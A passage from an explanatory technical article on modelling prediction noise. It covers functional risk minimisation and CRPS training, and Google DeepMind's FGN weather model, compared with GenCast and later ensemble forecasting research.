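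The user has to choose the number of Gaussians in the mixture, and five require 15 outputs for a single target. The loss can have many poor local minima, and the likelihood can still become infinite if one Gaussian shrinks onto a training point. Dividing the range of y into bins and using a softmax over them avoids the infinite likelihood, but it requires a fixed range and limits the resolution.

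If the target has several components, the network can also predict their covariances, as Dorta and colleagues' network did for images of faces. K components have K(K + 1)/2 variances and covariances, which is 5,050 for K = 100, and the distribution still has only one peak.

All of these models still assume that errors on different examples are independent. Suppose an instrument's only error is a random offset that changes from day to day, with a standard deviation of 1, but stays the same within each day. A network trained on many days of readings can correctly learn that each reading has a standard deviation of 1. But under the independence assumption, the average of 1,000 readings from one day would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, when the true value is 1.

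## Can the noise be placed in the function instead of the output?

Yes, the noise can be placed in the function, which means that each example or sample comes from a slightly different setting of the network's parameters. This matters most when a target has many components. If a network predicts a weather map, one random change to its parameters alters the whole map, so errors in neighbouring places are correlated without anyone specifying a covariance matrix. Google's weather forecasts have used a model of this kind since 2025, although it is less certain that they are good because of the function noise.

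### A separate function for every example

Alet and colleagues base their argument for function noise on pooled data. Suppose an analyst has house prices from two cities and fits a separate function to each. Merging the two files doesn't change the houses. If the cities differed in their functions before the merger, the argument goes, they still do afterwards, yet squared error now treats the difference as noise added to the price. The same applies to unrecorded differences within one city, so Alet and colleagues go to the limit and give every example its own function, which fits that example exactly:

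yᵢ = f(xᵢ; θᵢ)

The parameters θᵢ come from a distribution centred on shared parameters θ*. This is called a functional generative model, and the method for finding θ* is functional risk minimisation (FRM). Predictions use only θ*.

A straight line, λx + β, can predict a home's price from its floor area x. The intercept β may vary with the agent's commission, and the slope λ with the price per square metre in the neighbourhood. If λ differs by $500 per square metre between two neighbourhoods, the price of a 50 m² flat differs by $25,000 and the price of a 400 m² house by $200,000. Larger homes therefore have more variable prices, and the model reproduces this without a second output for the variance.

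Function noise and a Bayesian posterior are both distributions over parameters, but a posterior narrows as data accumulate. Function noise does not, because it describes real differences between houses, which remain however many the analyst collects.

The argument from pooled data supports a separate function for each source, but FRM uses a separate one for each example. Two houses in the same neighbourhood share a price level, yet FRM draws their functions independently. It therefore treats the errors on different examples as unrelated, as the output-noise models do.

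### The common losses as noise in the bias

Output noise is the special case in which only the bias, the constant added to the output, can vary. Write the network as g(x) + β. Only one value of the bias then fits example i:

βᵢ = yᵢ − g(xᵢ)

The difference βᵢ − β is the ordinary prediction error, so Gaussian noise on the bias gives squared error and Laplace noise gives absolute error, as before. Gumbel noise on a classifier's biases likewise gives cross-entropy.

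Even the error rate fits this scheme. Suppose that with probability p the biases stay unchanged, and otherwise the noise in them is so large that the label is a random class. With ten classes and p = 0.147, the network's top class has probability 0.232 and each other class has 0.085. The negative log-likelihood is 1.46 for a correct prediction and 2.46 for a wrong one, so the total over a dataset is a constant plus the number of mistakes.

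### From varying lines to a training loss

If the slope can vary too, we need to know how probable each departure from the central line is. FRM takes this from the loss L that the user cares about:

density of θᵢ is proportional to exp(−average over x of L(f(x; θᵢ), f(x; θ*)))

A function is more probable if its predictions are usually close to those of the central function. For a line and squared error, let a = λᵢ − λ and b = βᵢ − β. At input x the two lines differ by ax + b, and

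average of (ax + b)² = a² × (average of x²) + 2ab × (average of x) + b²

If x is standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1, this is a² + b². The density is then proportional to exp(−a² − b²), which makes a and b independent Gaussians with variance ½ each.

Example i lies on its own line, so its distance from the central line is

yᵢ − λxᵢ − β = axᵢ + b

This is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance (1 + xᵢ²)/2. Its negative log-likelihood is

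(yᵢ − λxᵢ − β)² / (1 + xᵢ²) + ½ log(1 + xᵢ²) + a constant

The logarithm doesn't depend on λ or β, so the training loss is the sum of the first terms. Each squared error is divided by 1 + x², so a point at x = 3 counts a tenth as much as one at x = 0.

The formula also measures how far the line has to move to reach a point, as the sum of the squared changes in its slope and intercept. Suppose a point at x = 3 lies 10 above the line. Raising the intercept alone would need b = 10, which gives b² = 100. Raising the slope by 3 and the intercept by 1 also reaches the point, and gives only 9 + 1 = 10. Squared error uses the first value, and FRM uses the second, which is the smallest possible.

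For a neural network, Alet and colleagues assume that a very small change in the parameters is enough to fit any one example, since a network has thousands of parameters and an example imposes only one condition. They can then treat the output as linear in the parameters. Let J be the list of slopes of the output at x with respect to each parameter, and H the curvature of the average loss. The loss for an error r becomes

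r² / (JᵀH⁻¹J) + log(JᵀH⁻¹J)

For the line, J is (x, 1) and H is a constant multiple of the identity matrix. In a network, both J and H change during training, so the logarithm can't be dropped.

For a single numerical target, placing the noise in the function is the same as adding output noise with a particular variance at each x. The two differ for images, which Alet and colleagues illustrate with a small network that detects edges. A tiny change to the network's parameters can shift the whole predicted image sideways or darken it, producing a large squared error in pixels, but no small change produces scattered black and white dots. FRM therefore gives a shifted image a much lower loss than a speckled one with the same pixel error.

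### Small experiments with mixed difficulty

In linear regression, the better method depended on where the noise was. Ordinary least squares had a 12% lower test error than FRM with Gaussian noise only in the intercept, but its error was up to 40% higher with noise only in the slope. These figures are plausible because, for many examples spread evenly over an interval, the sandwich formula gives errors in the fitted line that are 13% lower and 49% higher, respectively.

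In ten dimensions, least squares had four times the test error of FRM despite a lower training error, which is harder to explain. With ten independent Gaussian inputs and many examples, the sandwich formula gives a ratio of only 1.2, because the sum of ten squared inputs varies little relative to its mean. The fourfold gap probably depends on the number of examples or the distribution of the inputs.

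Another test used labels from a four-layer image network whose parameters changed from one example to the next. With only eight labelled images, ordinary training reached a training loss of zero and a test error of 0.125, while FRM had a training loss of 0.052 and a test error of 0.085. Since the data came from function noise, the experiment shows that the approximation works when its assumption is true, but does not test whether real photographs satisfy that assumption.

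The other two experiments are closer to practice. One used a weighted sum of 225 fixed features to estimate future rewards in a simple control problem, in which a car has to climb a hill. FRM did about as well as ordinary training when the features were evenly spaced, and had over 20% lower error when the features were crowded towards the centre. The other experiment put function noise in the decoder of a variational autoencoder for handwritten digits. A classifier that had to recognise the digits from the autoencoder's codes became slightly more accurate on ordinary MNIST and much more accurate on versions in which the digits also varied in colour or position. A convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere in an image, so a small change in them can recolour a whole digit.

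None of these tests compared FRM with a network that learns its output variance, the natural alternative in regression. FRM also requires a lot of computation, since each step needs a product with the inverse of H, which takes about ten times as much compute as running the network once. For language models, Alet and colleagues suggest varying only a prompt or a small set of added weights, but they report no experiments on this.

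### Scoring a forecast from its samples

Weather forecasters have made function noise practical by avoiding the likelihood altogether. They draw samples from the network and score them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and y the actual outcome. Then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. For each threshold z, the integrand is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be at most z?", and the integral adds up these scores over all thresholds. An equivalent formula needs only samples. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast,

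CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

The first term is the average distance from the samples to the outcome, and the second lowers the score when the samples are spread out. Suppose again that a target is −1 or +1 with equal chance. A forecast that always predicts 0 has a CRPS of 1, while one that draws −1 or +1 at random has an average CRPS of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. CRPS is strictly proper for a single numerical target, whatever the shape of the true distribution.

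With N samples x₁, …, x_N, an unbiased estimate is

(1/N) × sum of |xₙ − y| − 1/(2N(N − 1)) × sum over all pairs of |xₙ − xₘ|

where each pair counts twice, once in each order. For two samples this has a simple meaning. It is zero if the outcome lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer sample. With an outcome of 10, samples of 8 and 13 score 0, and samples of 12 and 15 score 2. A network can't exploit this by scattering its samples widely, because both will then often land far away on the same side.

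Dividing by 2N² instead would halve the reward for spread when N = 2, making the forecasts far too narrow, as in the diffusion example with λ = 0.5.

### FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced the functional generative network (FGN), developed at Google DeepMind. FGN takes the two most recent states of the atmosphere and produces the state six hours later, which consists of about 87 million numbers. All the randomness in that output comes from 32 numbers.

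For each sample, the computer draws the 32 numbers from a standard Gaussian and multiplies them by a learned matrix. The result adjusts the normalisation layers throughout the network, which rescale the values passing through it. The adjustment is the same at every location on the globe. In effect, the network runs with parameters

θ = θ* + Δε

where ε is the random vector and training learns both θ* and the matrix Δ. The new state then becomes part of the input for the next six hours, with a fresh draw of ε.

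FRM derives the distribution of the parameters from the loss, whereas FGN learns it from data. FGN also accounts separately for ignorance about the function. To do this, Alet, Price and colleagues trained four networks from different starting points and took 14 forecasts from each, 56 in all.

Training used two samples per example and took a weighted average of their CRPS over all variables, altitudes and locations. No term in this loss compares one location with another.

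Google's *WeatherNext 2* (2025) announced that forecasts in Search, Gemini and Pixel phones were using a model based on FGN. Google has since published the code and trained weights.

### Results against GenCast

GenCast, DeepMind's previous ensemble model, is a diffusion model trained on the joint distribution of the whole map. Alet, Price and colleagues compared 56-member ensembles from the two models on weather from 2023. To test how well the models captured relations between places, they took the average or maximum of the values in each region before computing CRPS. The regions ranged from 120 to 3,828 km across.

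| What the forecast is for | Average reduction in CRPS | Cases in which FGN was better |
|---|---|---|
| Single locations | 6.5% | 99.9% |
| Regional averages | 8.7% | 99.9% |
| Regional maxima | 7.5% | 99% |

FGN was also 4.8% better at predicting wind speed, which depends on two wind components that it predicts separately. Its average track for tropical cyclones three to five and a half days ahead was about as accurate as GenCast's forecast made a day later. FGN avoided the blurring that squared error causes, and it produced a 15-day forecast eight times faster than GenCast, because GenCast is a diffusion model and has to run its network many times per step.

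The rainfall results are less certain. Alet, Price and colleagues left them out of the main comparison because they did not trust the rainfall data enough to use it as ground truth.

### Right at every place, wrong on the map

A good CRPS at every location doesn't guarantee a realistic map. The table compares three forecasts for the earlier example of a 10 m/s storm in one of four grid cells. All three give every cell a 25% chance of the storm.

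| Forecast | Average CRPS per cell | CRPS for the total over four cells |
|---|---|---|
| One storm, in a random cell | 1.9 | 0 |
| Each cell decided independently | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Storms in all four cells or in none | 1.9 | 7.5 |

The single-cell scores can't distinguish the forecasts, but the score for the total can. This is why the regional results matter.

Alet, Price and colleagues suspect that the 32 numbers explain FGN's success. The network can't vary each location independently, because it has so few sources of randomness and applies the same adjustments everywhere. They speculate that this makes learning how the locations depend on each other the easiest way to get every location right.

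Limiting a network to a few random numbers rules out the second forecast in the table but not the third. A network with one random number could produce a storm in all four cells whenever that number falls in the lowest quarter of its distribution, and each cell would still have the correct 25% chance. The architecture must therefore also make the correct dependence between cells easier to learn than a wrong one, and there is no proof that it does.

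### What remains after matching size and time step

Part of FGN's lead over GenCast comes from differences other than where the noise is placed. Each of FGN's four networks has about 180 million parameters, compared with 57 million for GenCast, and FGN forecasts in steps of six hours instead of 12. Its last stage of training also ran over up to eight consecutive steps. This can teach the network about joint structure indirectly, since an unrealistic map at one step leads to wrong weather at individual locations later.

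Alet, Price and colleagues therefore tested smaller versions.

| Version of FGN | Single-location targets on which it matched or beat GenCast | Average reduction in CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| One network of GenCast's size, 12-hour steps, trained on single steps | 91% | 2.7% |
| The same, also trained over up to eight steps | 99.8% | 4.0% |
| Full FGN | 99.9% | 6.5% |

More than half of the 6.5% therefore comes from the larger networks, the ensemble of four, the shorter steps and the longer training. But the smallest version also generally beat GenCast on regional averages and maxima, so training on single locations alone can produce good joint forecasts.

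The tests don't show that function noise is the reason. GenCast differs from even the smallest FGN in its loss and in how it generates samples. A cleaner experiment would keep the network and the CRPS loss, and change only whether all locations share the same noise.

Other models suggest that sharing the noise isn't essential. AIFS-ENS, from the European weather centre ECMWF, also trains on a form of CRPS but feeds separate noise into each of the 40,320 points of its internal grid. The network then mixes information between the points, which can turn independent noise into related errors. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven machine-learning ensembles, which did not include FGN, and AIFS-ENS had the best scores for joint structure.

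### Honeycombs and unstable forecasts

FGN's maps sometimes contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the mesh inside the network. They are most visible in humidity at high altitudes, which has a small weight in the loss. Alet, Price and colleagues suggest that the noise vector, with 32 numbers, may be slightly too small, which would force false relations between neighbouring points, and that a somewhat larger one might help.

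One of the original four networks also produced several unstable forecasts, so they replaced it with a network trained from another starting point. In versions trained only on single steps, roughly one forecast in a thousand had broken down into artefacts by day 15, but they found no such cases after training over several steps.

### Scoring the joint distribution directly

Several 2026 models add a term for joint structure to the loss, so they rely less on the architecture. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) adds a CRPS term on the waves that make up a map. It reports stable training with high-dimensional noise and argues that a small noise vector like FGN's is unnecessary. The loss for the climate model in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) scores the strength and position of each wave, alongside CRPS at single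 locations.

Another choice is the energy score, which *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) computes over the whole map. It has the same form as CRPS, but replaces |X − y| with the distance between two entire maps. The average energy scores for the three storm forecasts are 5.3, 5.8 and 8.1, so the correct forecast has the best score.

However, the gap between 5.3 and 5.8 is small for a forecast that often has no storm or several storms. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) notes that the energy score can be insensitive to relations between places. It measures this by shuffling the ensemble members separately at each weather station. Shuffling keeps the distribution at each station but destroys the relations between stations, so any change in the score must come from losing those relations.

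CRPS training can also be combined with diffusion. *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (2026) adds denoising tasks during training, but the finished model still produces each sample in one pass.

*Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues, 2026) compared CRPS training with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, at equal model size and computing budget. On four simulated systems, including turbulent fluids, CRPS training usually gave intervals with better coverage. Most of that advantage disappeared when flow matching worked on the full maps instead of a compressed version, though it was then much slower. Coverage is computed for each location separately, so these results don't establish which method gives better joint forecasts.

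### Noise elsewhere in the network

Some models keep the shared noise but change where it enters. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (Zhdanov, Lucic and colleagues, 2026) adds it to the gates of the network's feed-forward layers, which control how strongly each internal feature passes through. Ten days ahead, this model's CRPS for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface was 258, compared with 242 for FGN and 254 for GenCast. But the model was trained on maps six times coarser, so the comparison doesn't show where it is better to add the noise. The flood model in *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) uses the same noise vector for all grid points and forecast times.

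Adamov and colleagues added function noise to four already trained weather models that each give a single forecast. They multiplied the models' weights by random factors close to 1, and each ensemble member kept its own altered weights for the whole forecast. Ten days ahead, the resulting ensembles recovered much of the skill of AIFS-ENS without further training. The best place for the noise was different in every model, so each new model needs its own search.

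Their main failure is a real example of the third storm forecast. At single locations, the ensembles' spread was about right, at 0.94 to 1.11 times the typical error. For the average over the whole map, the spread of three of the four ensembles was 1.6, 2.5 and 3.2 times too large, because each set of weights shifted the entire map in one direction. Noise in the function makes errors at different locations correlated, but training has to make those correlations correct.

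Uncertainty about today's weather is a further source of error, but FGN starts all its forecasts from the same estimate of the atmosphere. *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) combines each of eight parameter settings with six perturbed starting states. It reports 54% lower track errors for 90 tropical cyclones, averaged over all the rival systems rather than measured against the strongest one. One rival was the FGN-based WeatherNext Cyclones, for which Google DeepMind (2026) reports a position error of around 100 km three days ahead.

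They also conclude that perturbing the state helps more with a cyclone's track, and varying the parameters helps more with its intensity. For 69 of 88 cyclones, perturbing the state gave the better track forecast from at least one starting time, and for 58, varying the parameters gave the better intensity forecast. With several starting times per cyclone, chance alone would often produce at least one such result. The effect on tracks is more convincing because it was larger and lasted across forecast times.

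Function noise can also depend on the input. In *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)*, Haq (2026) trained networks with about 1,000 parameters that generate a distribution of weights for each x, intended to give wider predictions for inputs unlike the training data. Outside the training range, the predicted variance grew roughly in line with the error on step and quadratic curves, but on a sine curve the error grew faster than the variance, so the predictions were still overconfident.
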